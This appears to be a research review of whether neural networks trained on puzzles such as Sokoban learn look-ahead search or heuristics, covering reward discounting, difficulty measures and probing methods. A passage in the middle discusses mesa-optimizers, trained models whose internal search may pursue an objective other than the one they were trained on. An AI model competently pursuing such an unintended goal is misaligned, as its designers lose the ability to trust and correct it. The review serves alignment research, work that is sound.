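# Planning horizon, reward delay and puzzle difficulty in experiments on learned search

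## The puzzles and the question they are used to test

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the program scores well on a task. The people who run the training choose the task and how it is scored, but not the method the network uses, and for many tasks several methods would work. A network that solves a thirty-move puzzle may be using look-ahead, which means computation, before acting, about states several moves in the future. Or it may be using a heuristic, a learned rule that picks a move from features of the current position without working out consequences.

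Researchers use small puzzles to test whether training produces a network that looks ahead or one with better heuristics, and whether the answer depends on how much foresight the task demands. The share of puzzles solved does not show how a network chooses its moves. For example, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of network on the puzzle game Sokoban and tested them on unseen levels of the same easy kind. A network with a memory, which updated its internal state several times before each move, solved 99% of them, and a conventional image-processing network with no memory solved 96%.

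### The puzzles

Sokoban, Japanese for "warehouse keeper", is a video game that Hiroyuki Imabayashi created in 1981. The player moves one square at a time around a walled grid and must get every box onto a marked target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is empty, and boxes can't be pulled. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is unsolvable, which is called a deadlock. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1997 proof by Culberson that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that solves every level quickly as levels grow. Most of the experiments use Boxoban, a collection of levels that Guez and colleagues generated. Each level is a 10×10 grid with a solid outer wall and four boxes.

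The sliding-tile puzzle is a square tray of numbered tiles with one gap, usually eight tiles on a 3×3 board or fifteen on a 4×4 board. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the aim is to put the tiles in order. The player can undo any move by sliding the tile back, so a mistake takes time to fix but never makes the puzzle unsolvable. The same is true of mazes, where the solver must find a route between two points and can always go back after a wrong turn.

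Lights Out is played on a grid of lights, usually five by five. Pressing a light toggles it and its direct neighbours, and the player has to turn every light off. The order of the presses doesn't matter and pressing the same light twice has no effect, so a solution is a set of squares to press, which can be found with ordinary linear algebra.

The most abstract of the puzzles uses a directed graph, a set of points (vertices) with one-way arrows (edges) between them. Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave a network the arrows of a loop-free graph in random order, along with a start and a goal, and trained it to name the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. The task has the same structure as a simple kind of proof. Suppose that mammals have fur, that anything with fur sheds, that mammals are warm-blooded and that warm-blooded animals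 can shiver. To prove that Alice, a mammal, can shiver, the right first step is to infer that she is warm-blooded. Inferring that she has fur is just as valid, but it leads only to shedding, and the solver has to follow the chain to find that out.

Puzzles of this size suit the question for two practical reasons. First, a program can generate as many instances as training needs, so a network cannot get far by memorising answers. The easiest Boxoban set has 900,000 training levels. Kim, He and colleagues drew new graphs throughout training, 883 million examples in one experiment, and discarded any that also appeared in the test. Second, an ordinary search program can find the best solution for comparison. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did this for Boxoban with A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest solutions,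 which took from a few seconds to 15 minutes per level on one processor.

Experimenters can also set the difficulty, though this takes some care. When Kim, He and colleagues built their graphs by a simple random procedure, most instances required the solver to look only one or two steps ahead, and instances became exponentially rarer as the required lookahead grew. A network trained on such graphs has little need to search. It may do well with a shortcut, a heuristic that relies on a regularity in the training instances that need not hold elsewhere.

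### How the networks learn

Most of the Sokoban studies use reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the results of its own play. At each step the network receives the state of the puzzle, as a picture or coded map of the board, and selects an action, such as a move to the left. In these studies the network is the policy, the rule that chooses an action in each situation. The game then returns a new state and a reward, a number the experimenters assigned to certain events. In the study by Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), the network earned 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. An episode is one attempt at a level, and it ends when the network solves the level or reaches the move limit.

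Training tries to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. If R_t is the reward at step t, the return from that step is

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Taufeeque and colleagues set it to 0.97, so a reward thirty moves away, the median solution length in the easiest Boxoban training set, keeps about 40% of its value. The network learns both a policy and an estimate of the return it can expect from each state. Training makes an action more likely in similar states when the return that follows it exceeds the estimate, and less likely when the return falls short.

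This kind of training is model-free, meaning the network has no separate model of the game in which to try out moves before making them. The network gets no instruction to look ahead and no information about which of its thirty moves deserved credit for a solved level. Assigning credit is harder when the reward is sparse, that is, when it comes only at the end of the task or rarely before that.

Supervised next-step training is simpler. The network receives a puzzle and a correct next step, and training raises the probability it assigns to that step. Kim, He and colleagues trained their graph networks this way. When a graph had several paths to the goal, they picked one at random as the training answer, but in the test they accepted a step along any of them. There is no delay, since the network gets feedback on each answer immediately. It still has to look ahead, because it must work out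 where the arrows lead before it can choose the right one.

### Heuristics, plans and search

Researchers in this field do not all mean the same thing by planning. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions that a network represents internally before taking them, and search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. A network could have a plan without any search if a heuristic supplied the whole sequence at once. Taufeeque and colleagues found strong evidence that their Sokoban network represents its future moves and acts on them, but they could not find several plans present at the same time or anything that compared their values. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later traced how the same network builds its plans. It extends routes from the boxes and the targets,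 cuts back those that run into obstacles and suppresses the weaker of two conflicting routes, which is much closer to search.

Bush and colleagues use a definition that falls between the two. They count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Guez and colleagues preferred to judge by behaviour, expecting a network that plans to cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data and do better when it has more time to compute. They questioned whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Bush and colleagues answer that such behaviour might come from complicated heuristics, and that one has to look inside the network to know. For comparing easy and hard training, the behavioural standard seems too weak on its own, because a shortcut and a search may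 behave alike on every training level and differ only on untested levels.

A network could also solve a puzzle using neither heuristics nor search. One that had learned the algebra of Lights Out would solve it without considering any alternatives. A maze without loops can be solved by filling in every dead end, then every dead end that this creates, until only the route remains. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, attributes this procedure to a small trained network. The procedure is exact and, with enough repetitions, works on a maze of any size without comparing plans.

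Whether a network searches or relies on heuristics matters to researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself runs an optimization process, such as search, toward some objective. That objective may differ from the one used to score the model in training. A Sokoban network might search for ways to get boxes onto targets, or for ways to reach some other state that happened to accompany reward in every training level, and its training scores would be the same either way. On an unfamiliar level, a network with poor heuristics will probably just play badly, whereas one that searches could competently pursue the wrong objective. Not every task should produce a mesa-optimizer.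 Tic-tac-toe, the example in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, needs only simple rules, but one argument holds that harder tasks make mesa-optimizers more likely, and researchers can test this with small puzzles. In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) present their Sokoban work as a first step towards detecting mesa-optimizers automatically, understanding their goals and changing them.

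### A worked Sokoban position

The following level has two boxes. In the diagram, # is a wall, @ is the player, $ is a box, a full stop is a target, and a blank square is open floor.

```
#######
#@$.$.#
#   ###
#######
```

A network that follows the heuristic "push the nearest box onto the nearest target" moves right once, which pushes the left box onto the left target. Under the rewards described above, this move earns 1 immediately, but it also makes the level unsolvable. The right box has walls above and below it, so it can only move along the row, and the player would have to stand on the square the left box now occupies to push it onto the right target. The left box is also stuck, because it has a wall above it and the other box beside it, and the player cannot reach its far side to push it back.

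A solver that looks ahead begins with the same two choices, since the walls permit only a move right or a move down. It finds that after a move right, no box could ever move again and one would still be off its target, so it rejects that move and considers the move down. The player can then walk along the lower passage, step up onto the left target and push the right box onto its target, then return by the same passage to the starting square and push the left box onto its target. This solution takes eleven moves, the fewest possible.

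The discount factor, γ, determines which of these counts as better play. With γ at 0.97, the eleven-move solution has a return of about 8.0, while the greedy push followed by wandering until the 120-move limit has a return of about −2.2. With γ at 0.5, the solution's return is roughly −0.1 and the greedy push's is 0.8, because discounting reduces the bonus of 10 at the eleventh move to about 0.01. A network trained with γ at 0.5 would therefore do better on its training objective by making the greedy push, even though that ruins the level.

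Larger networks make this mistake on full-sized levels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked at levels that their trained network could solve only with six extra rounds of computation before its first move. Without them, the network put its first box on a target about four moves too early on average.

A correct answer to the small level, however, would reveal little, because a solver could also avoid the trap without look-ahead by using the heuristic "fill the far end of a row first". That heuristic would fail on a level where the far target has to be filled later. To distinguish look-ahead from the use of a heuristic, an experimenter needs levels on which all the plausible heuristics fail, and it is hard to be sure of having thought of every one.

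### What the experiments vary

The experiments vary three properties of the puzzles. Solution length is the smallest number of moves needed to solve a puzzle. Reward delay is the number of moves between an action and the reward it helps produce. The third property is puzzle difficulty, which experimenters raise by adding boxes, enlarging the board or keeping only puzzles that an earlier network failed to solve.

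Changing one of these often changes another. If the lower passage in the worked position wound through ten more squares, the solution would grow from 11 moves to 31, and the first reward on that route would come at the fifteenth move instead of the fifth. The decision at the start would be no harder, because the same short check would still rule out the greedy push. If a network did worse on the longer version, the cause could be the length of the plan, the delay or the unfamiliar layout, and its score would not be enough to tell which.

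Training a network on harder instances can change the method it learns, whereas testing a finished network measures how well its existing method handles them. Guez and colleagues trained on levels with four boxes and tested on levels with up to seven. The maze network learned on 9×9 mazes and was tested on a 33×33 one. Both are tests of extrapolation, meaning performance on instances longer, larger or harder than any in training, and neither shows what a network would have learned from training on harder puzzles.

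## Why harder tasks might favour learned search, and why they might not

The claim that hard tasks lead to learned search comes mainly from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Hubinger and colleagues start from the idea that good policies are rare among all possible policies, and they measure the work of finding one in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Solving a given range of puzzles reliably takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply some by tuning the network's heuristics to suit the puzzles, and the network can supply others each time it plays by searching for a good sequence of moves in the current puzzle.

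Developers usually spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, so Hubinger and colleagues expect training to do most of the optimisation on many tasks and produce a set of heuristics. Their exceptions were chess, Go and shogi, for which the best programs in 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search. They suggest that search is attractive in these games because the positions vary so much. A search only has to find a good move in the present position, whereas a heuristic has to work in every position the network may meet.

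### A toy model of the trade-off

The 2019 paper includes a small model of this choice. Suppose a task consists of N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy, and that training has P bits to spend. To produce a network that can supply x bits of its own on each instance, training has to spend f(x) bits. It divides the remainder evenly among the instances. The best x is then

x* = argmax_x [ (P − f(x))/N + x ]

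where argmax means the value of x that makes the expression largest.

As an invented example, suppose P is 100,000 bits and a search procedure that supplies 20 bits per instance takes 10,000 bits to find. With 100 instances, heuristics alone supply 1,000 bits per instance and the network with search supplies 900 + 20 = 920, so heuristics do better. With 1,000 instances, heuristics alone supply 100 bits per instance and the network with search supplies 90 + 20 = 110, so search does better. The two are equal at f(x)/x instances, which is 10,000/20 = 500 here.

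P does not affect this comparison, as long as it is large enough for training to produce the search. The formula includes neither solution length nor required look-ahead, which is the number of steps a solver must examine to choose the right next move. Harder puzzles could raise N, because an extra box or a larger board multiplies the possible positions. They could also raise f(x), which would favour heuristics, if it is harder to train a search that can solve them.

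The assumption that instances have nothing in common is the weakest part of the model. In the discussion below *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one commenter pointed out that the language model GPT-2 handles many tasks with a single policy, so training on one task helps with the others. Sokoban levels overlap in a similar way. The rule against pushing a box into a non-target corner holds in every level, so a network does not have to learn it separately for each. Another commenter rejected the assumption that f(x) is the same however varied the task, arguing that efficient search depends on knowledge of the particular problem. Hubinger and colleagues accept in a footnote that this assumption holds only approximately.

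### Storing answers or computing them

Solution length matters more in their other main argument, which is about compression. Training tends to favour simple functions, partly because the network has a limited size and partly because many training methods penalise complexity directly. Hubinger and colleagues use the example of a single long, complicated maze. A list of every turn grows with the maze, but a procedure for finding a path through any maze stays the same size. If the preference for simplicity is strong enough, training could produce a search procedure even if the network trains only on that maze.

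A puzzle with three choices at every move, in which every sequence of moves leads to a different position, has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten moves. A rule that stores an answer for each needs that many entries. A search procedure needs only a short description, but it has to examine positions every time it runs. If it searches outwards from both the start and the goal until the two sets of positions meet, each side covers five moves, or 3⁵ = 243 positions.

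| Solution length | Stored answers | Search from the start | Search from both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves | 59,049 | 59,049 | 2 × 243 = 486 |
| 20 moves | about 3.5 billion | about 3.5 billion | 2 × 59,049 = 118,098 |

The search columns count only the furthest positions, and including the nearer ones would increase the totals by about half. Searching from both ends also requires a known goal, moves that the solver can run backwards, and enough memory to hold one set of positions while looking for a match in the other. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues analysed similarly extends routes from both the boxes and the targets.

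The network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million weights, clearly too few to store the solutions to its 900,000 training levels. With a median solution of thirty moves, those levels contain something like 27 million correct moves. But a network that cannot store the answers need not search for them, because it can use heuristics that take little space to encode. "Keep boxes out of corners", for example, covers a huge number of positions. Limited storage therefore favours search only where no compact set of heuristics is enough.

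### What the network and its training contribute

Hubinger and colleagues also list features of the learning system that could tip the balance:

- **Model capacity.** A network that can represent many kinds of algorithm is more likely to have a search procedure within reach. Its size still limits how much it can store, which favours compressed policies.
- **Memory across steps.** A network that keeps intermediate results can continue a computation from one move to the next.
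- **Penalties on computation time.** These favour working out heuristics in advance, during training. As a speculative conjecture, they propose that the smallest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer.
- **Built-in search.** If programmers supply a search procedure, the network has less need to learn one.

The main Sokoban network, a recurrent convolutional network called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has the kind of memory they describe. Taufeeque and colleagues ran its three layers three times per move, which gives nine sequential layers of computation. Researchers can add thinking steps, which are extra rounds of computation on the same observation before the network acts. Six thinking steps add 54 layers.

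### Reasons why hard training may not produce search

An untrained network rarely solves hard puzzles, so they give it almost nothing to learn from. If a puzzle has three choices per move and a single ten-move solution, a network that moves at random will solve it in ten moves once in 59,049 attempts. It will solve a three-move puzzle in three moves once in 27. In an even mixture of the two, the short puzzles produce 2,187 times as many early successes, and short-sighted rules are often enough to solve them. Moving from those rules to search may be hard, because training changes the weights in small steps that mostly have to improve the score, and Hubinger and colleagues note that much of a search procedure may have to be in place before it helps. The lack of early feedback is less severe where the network earns a reward for each box, as in the Sokoban studies, and it largely disappears in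 supervised next-step training.

A network may also find a shortcut. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to report which vertices of a graph are connected by a path. The graphs had 20 vertices, with each possible edge present with probability 0.08. The network got nearly every new graph of this kind entirely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains, or of two separate groups in which every vertex has an edge to every other. The researchers attribute such failures to a heuristic that predicts a path when both vertices have many edges, which is usually correct on random graphs.

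The difficulty of the training graphs mattered, but in the opposite direction from what the 2019 argument might suggest. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve the task exactly as long as no two connected vertices are more than 3^L edges apart. Two layers are therefore enough for the test chains, which are nine edges long, so lack of depth did not cause the failure. They show that training graphs within this limit strengthen the exact method, while a large share of graphs beyond it strengthens the heuristic. When they left the harder graphs out of training, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact method. That method follows all paths at once and does not compare plans, so the result is more about algorithms and shortcuts than about search. Still, it suggests that harder training helps only up to the limit of what the network can compute.

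Search also has to fit within the computation the network can do. It proceeds in rounds, each depending on the one before, so a wider network does not reduce the number of rounds. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, centres his objection to the compression argument on this limit. A program with a short description can take a long time to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is about as short as a sorting program can be. Training, however, looks for the best weights within a fixed budget of computation and memory, and every position a search examines uses budget that could have gone to better heuristics. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a policy with too little computation can match the best one on every training task and still fail on longer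 ones.

Finally, heuristics may be good enough even for hard tasks. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, chooses its moves with a hand-written search. A participant in the *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* discussion believed that the program would still play chess at about International Master level, one title below grandmaster, without that search. A sceptic in the same thread added that AlphaZero's search relies on a perfect simulator of the game, and that agents for the video games Dota and StarCraft had succeeded without such a search. The sceptic thought a large enough bundle of heuristics could reach any level of performance.

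Another commenter replied with a game in which this looks impossible. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and after each turn the program replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code with no usable pattern. After ten turns the first bit decides the winner. Computing the outcomes of the 1,024 possible sequences seems to be the only way to play well. The sceptic then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted to having no definition of them. Vendrov makes a similar exception for randomized mazes, which have few regularities to exploit, so a network loses little by searching. The two sides are closer here than they first appear. If a hard puzzle still has regularities, a network can do well enough with heuristics, however long the solution is.

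### Replies and refinements

Vendrov defines search much as Taufeeque and colleagues do. He later added a note on a reply by John Wentworth, who argued that general-purpose heuristics exist and that search has a recursive structure. Someone planning a route through a maze can ignore the walls to estimate the distance to the goal, or split the route at a halfway point and solve each part in the same way. This kind of search examines far fewer positions than the table above suggests, which somewhat weakens the budget objection. It also makes heuristics harder to distinguish from search. *Searching for Search* (2022) says that researchers do not really know what search is and have very little idea which algorithms to expect from neural networks.

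*Institutional AI* (2026) restated the 2019 argument as three pressures: compression, diversity and task complexity. The paper links difficulty to mesa-optimization most directly through task complexity, arguing that tasks which require planning inherently benefit from internal search. Vendrov's objection applies to this step, because a task can benefit from a search that the network lacks the compute to run.

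Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something narrower about long horizons. They consider an agent that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and that fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent. From its choices alone, an observer can work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

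√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound falls from about 0.25 for ten sub-goals to 0.07 for a hundred. The choices of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes give no useful information about these probabilities.

This supports the idea that competence over long horizons requires knowledge of consequences, which a search would also need. It is weaker evidence about puzzles. When the result of every move is certain, P is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero for any n above 1, so longer goals can't tighten it. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other, which is true of mazes but not of Sokoban. And a policy can reflect the consequences of moves without computing them before it acts.

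### Where the predictions differ

| What the experimenter changes | If hard training produces search | If it produces better heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Harder training instances, same test | Thinking steps help more than they did after easy training | Scores may rise, but thinking steps help no more than before |
| A test without the regularities of the training set | Scores fall a little | Scores collapse |
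| More required look-ahead in the test, same solution length | The network needs more thinking steps but can still succeed | Scores fall, and thinking steps do not restore them |
| Training instances beyond the network's computation | More layers or repeats let it use them | They strengthen the shortcut |

Taufeeque and colleagues varied the number of thinking steps only at test time. Thinking steps helped more on levels with longer solutions, but the benefit did not correlate with the number of positions that the A* algorithm had to examine. One would expect such a correlation if the network searched in a similar way.

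Extrapolation to larger instances is also hard to interpret. A network can succeed on them without search, by filling dead ends, and a network that does search may fail on them because it runs out of computation. Giving the same network more thinking steps can help to identify the cause of a failure, because a network that only lacked computation should then succeed, while one that relies on a broken shortcut should still fail.

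## Measuring how much look-ahead an instance needs and whether a network uses it

Testing whether harder training leads to look-ahead requires measuring how far ahead a solver must look in a given puzzle and whether the network looks that far. Few studies measure the required look-ahead directly. Most describe difficulty by the number of moves, the number of boxes or the failures of some other solver, and which of two puzzles counts as harder can depend on the measure used.

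### Required look-ahead

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues give an exact definition for their graph puzzles, in which the solver has to name the next vertex on a path from a start to a goal. Let P be the path to the goal and |P| its number of steps. Let S₁, S₂ and so on be the other paths that leave the start and share no later vertex with P. The required look-ahead is

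L = min( |P|, max |S_i| )

The two terms correspond to two ways of choosing the first step. A solver can follow the arrows to the goal, which takes |P| steps. It can also follow the rival paths until all of them have ended elsewhere, then pick the only first step left, which takes as many steps as the longest rival. L is the smaller of these two step counts.

If the path to the goal has six steps and its only rival ends after two, L is min(6, 2) = 2, because the solver can rule out the rival after two steps without examining the rest of the correct path. If the correct path had sixty steps, L would still be 2. If the correct path had six steps and the rival had five, L would be 5. With a ten-step rival, L would be 6, since the solver would reach the goal before the rival ended.

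L describes a single decision, and a solver that continues along the path may meet another fork with a different L. The formula also leaves out the number of rivals. One three-step rival and twenty three-step rivals both give L = 3, although a solver that checks them one at a time does far more work in the second case. The number of rounds of computation can also be smaller than L. Saparov and colleagues found that their networks join short paths into longer ones, which can double the distance covered with each layer, so a look-ahead of 16 could take as few as four layers. A network that has found a shortcut may choose correctly without looking L steps ahead.

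### Other measures of difficulty

| Measure | What it reflects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solution length | How many moves the solver has to make | Long stretches with nothing to decide |
| Branching | How many moves are available at each point | Whether the wrong moves fail at once or much later |
| Number of boxes | How many arrangements are possible | Whether the boxes get in each other's way |
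| Irreversibility | What a mistake costs | How early a solver could detect the mistake |
| Positions a solver program examines | The work for that program | The work for a solver with different heuristics |
| Failures of a reference network | What similar networks find hard | Why the network failed |
| Human difficulty | What people find hard | What networks find hard |

Solution length is the easiest of these to control. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made sliding-tile puzzles by moving tiles at random from the solved position, then used an A* solver to check that the shortest solution had the length they wanted. They caution that a longer solution is not necessarily harder for every policy. Consistent with this, their model completed 45% of the text-based science tasks with the shortest reference solutions, 69% of those in the middle group and 57% of those with the longest. Length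 was a poor guide to the scores, but the groups contained different tasks and allowed different numbers of decisions, so the results don't show that length made the tasks easier.

There is better evidence on this from human players. *Difficulty Rating of Sokoban Puzzle* (Jarušek and Pelánek, 2010) analysed 2,000 solved Sokoban problems and 785 hours of play. A technical report on the same project (Jarušek and Pelánek, 2010) describes very large differences in difficulty between puzzles, which earlier research had not explained. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (Baghal, 2026) summarises how well various measures predicted human difficulty. The number of positions in a puzzle had a correlation of −0.11 with difficulty, which was not significant, and the number of pushes in the shortest solution had a correlation of only 0.30. A measure of how far the puzzle splits into independent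 parts reached 0.82, and a measure based on a simulated player wandering through the positions reached 0.76. The last two figures are different kinds of correlation, so the gap between them means little.

The decomposition measure's success is interesting because the measure seems close to required look-ahead. If four boxes don't interfere with each other, a solver can deliver one without considering the other three, however many moves that takes. But if the first box can block the last, the solver has to consider both from the start. These results are about people, though, and Jarušek and Pelánek stress that the puzzles that are hard for humans differ from those that are hard for computers.

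The number of positions a solver examines depends heavily on the solver. Baghal's solver branches only when the player pushes a box and treats all the squares the player can walk to as one position, so a long walk adds nothing to the count. The A* solver that Taufeeque and colleagues used estimates the remaining work by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target. This ignores interference between boxes, so the solver may examine many positions in a level where two boxes are closest to the same target. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the benefit of thinking steps did not track the A* count, but they acknowledge that the network might be searching with a different heuristic, in which case the benefit and the count need not agree.

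Changing a level generator to get more solvable levels can unintentionally make the test easier. Baghal trained a network to generate Sokoban levels and then reduced the randomness in its choices. The share of solvable levels rose by 3.8 percentage points, but the levels had more walls and the solver's median effort fell by 36%.

Guez and colleagues built the medium and hard Boxoban sets by filtering out levels that progressively better-trained networks could solve. This is a practical way to find levels that are hard for a good policy, but it is somewhat circular. The hard set consists of levels that one kind of network failed to solve, whether because of short look-ahead or some other weakness, and a network of a different design may score well on it because it has different weaknesses.

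### Longer solutions with nothing more to decide

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) tried to measure long-horizon planning in large language models by lengthening the solutions to simple Sokoban levels. Each level is a straight corridor one square wide, with the player at one end, the target at the other and one box between them. The 80 levels cover corridor lengths from 5 to 100 squares in steps of 5, each in four rotations. The models had to write out every move in advance without feedback, and an answer counted only if it matched the shortest solution exactly. The researchers tested three models from 2025 (DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B) without training them, so they varied solution length only at test time.

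Accuracy fell consistently once solutions needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a fundamental constraint on forward planning, but the right move in the corridor is always the same. A 100-square corridor therefore requires as little look-ahead as a 5-square one, and the added length mainly increases the number of moves the model has to count.

The researchers, too, attribute the errors to miscounting. If a model miscounts with probability p at each square, its chance of a correct answer in a corridor of ℓ squares is (1 − p)^ℓ. For example, if p were 2%, that chance would be about 60% at 25 squares and 13% at 100. The formula does not explain why GPT-5-mini did unexpectedly well at 50 squares, possibly because of memorisation.

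A second experiment supports the counting explanation more directly. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini a planning program, so the model only had to describe the level and the program worked out the moves. This improved accuracy modestly. In four attempts at each of the 80 levels, the model's description had a syntax error only seven times. Most of the other failures came from valid descriptions of the wrong level, often ones that made the solution too short. Poor look-ahead can't explain those failures, because the model was no longer doing the planning. Monti and colleagues call their benchmark only a lower bound on planning ability, which seems right.

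This counting problem doesn't arise for the small networks in most Sokoban experiments, because they choose one move at a time and see the new board after each. A longer solution gives them more chances to make a mistake and usually delays the reward.

### Reversible and irreversible moves

The definition of L assumes that every path ends, but in sliding tiles the player can always make another move, and in Sokoban the player can walk in circles. The benefit of look-ahead in these puzzles depends on whether the player can undo a mistake.

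Saparov and colleagues counted a step as correct if it lay on any path to the goal. Under that rule, no sliding-tile move would count as wrong, because the player can undo any move. Look-ahead only helps the player finish sooner. If the move limit is generous, a network with crude heuristics may eventually wander to the solution. The share of puzzles solved is therefore a poor measure of look-ahead unless the limit is tight or the experimenter also compares the number of moves with the shortest solution.

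In Sokoban, a level can't be solved after a push that causes a deadlock, however many moves are allowed. The look-ahead needed to avoid such a push depends on how many pushes later the deadlock becomes visible. In the two-box level worked through earlier, a solver could reject the greedy push by examining that push alone, although the solution took eleven moves. In other levels, a push may look harmless until several more boxes have moved.

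Li and colleagues compare sliding tiles and Sokoban in a study of when a policy should look at the board again. They trained a vision-language model to choose whether to make one, two, four or eight moves before its next look. In sliding tiles, a run of bad moves only wastes those moves. In one of their Sokoban examples, a policy that always makes four moves between looks miscounts its pushes and, on the third move, pushes a box into a corner, where it gets stuck. The trained policy, which can vary the number of moves, looks again right after the risky push and solves the level.

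This flexibility helped less in Sokoban than in sliding tiles, though it might be expected to help more where mistakes are permanent. The flexible policy solved 60.9% of the sliding puzzles, against 45.3% for the best fixed number of moves, and 35.9% of the Sokoban levels, against 32.8%. But the policy was allowed 15 looks in sliding tiles and only 6 in Sokoban, where a policy that made one move per look could not have finished any solution longer than six moves. The researchers also set difficulty by solution length in sliding tiles and by the number of boxes in Sokoban. The comparison is a good illustration of the harm an irreversible mistake does, but it can't be used to estimate how much irreversibility adds to difficulty.

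### Three tests for look-ahead

Researchers usually test whether a trained network looks ahead by giving it extra time or larger puzzles, or by examining its activations, the numbers its units compute while it runs.

One test is to give the network extra thinking steps and measure the planning effect, which is the gain in the share of levels solved. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7% on medium-difficulty levels, and that going beyond sixteen reduced it slightly. A gain shows that the network can use more computation, but not what that computation does. A network that fills dead ends, or one that needs several rounds to pass information across the board, would also benefit.

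The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. Most of the planning effect appeared in the first 70 million training moves, and it grew a little more until 200 million. After that it held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network had learned when to take extra time on its own, so extra time from the experimenter would help less. If so, the gain can shrink while planning improves. The test also cannot be used on a network without memory, which would compute the same answer each time it saw the same board.

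The main Sokoban network could not accept boards larger than 10×10 because its final stage has a fixed size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that stage with probes, simple models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations, and used them to choose the next move. On a public collection of levels, the modified network solved 221 of 486 levels within the original size limit and 64 of 484 that were more than ten squares in both directions.

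Memory of particular training levels can hardly explain the 64 successes, but the 420 failures could have several causes. The replacement stage reproduced the original network's choices only 77.9% of the time on medium-difficulty levels, the collection has different layouts and sometimes more boxes, and a longer route may exceed what the network can compute. Failure on larger puzzles therefore doesn't show that a network has no look-ahead. Testing with extra thinking steps does not always resolve this, because on simple zig-zag corridors the network still failed beyond a certain size.

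A probe can show whether a network represents its future moves. The best probe Taufeeque and colleagues trained predicts, for each square of the board, the direction in which a box will next leave that square. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions, was 86.4%. That score alone does not show that the network uses the information, so the researchers also changed the activations and checked whether the network's moves changed to match.

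Suppose h is the list of activations at one square and p is the list of weights with which the probe detects "up". The probe's reading is the product h·p. To raise the reading to a chosen value α with the smallest possible change, they set

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the reading is 12 and α is 30, the edit adds exactly enough to bring it to 30. If the reading is already 35, nothing changes. They also set the readings for the other directions to zero.

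The network's next move followed edits based on the box probe in 49.3% of cases on average. The edits often failed when they would have pushed a box into an obvious deadlock. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a deadlock. A similar probe for the player's movements had an F1 of 72.3%, but edits based on it worked in only 7.1% of cases. A probe can therefore predict a network's behaviour fairly well from information that has little influence on that behaviour.

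Bush and colleagues tested their interventions on 200 handmade levels. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that most of those levels did not require long-term planning, and they used 24,000 positions from the hard Boxoban set instead.

A successful intervention shows that the network holds a plan and acts on it, but not how the network arrived at the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar probe on a network without memory and got an F1 of 84.5%, though on medium rather than hard levels. That network forms its plan in a single pass through its layers, which could be a small search or a good set of heuristics. Combining the tests is more informative. The box probe showed that the main network's plan became longer and more accurate during the thinking steps, which is good evidence that the extra time goes into improving the plan.

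### Isolating the effect of training

All three tests describe a finished network. To learn whether harder training caused its look-ahead, an experimenter has to train several networks that differ only in the difficulty of their training puzzles and give all of them the same tests. With three levels of difficulty, the results fill a grid:

| | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
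| **Easy training** | A | B | C |
| **Medium training** | D | E | F |
| **Hard training** | G | H | I |

Each cell should hold the share of puzzles solved, the planning effect and, if possible, the intervention results. Comparing A, B and C shows how one network's performance changes as the test gets harder, while comparing C, F and I shows the effect of training.

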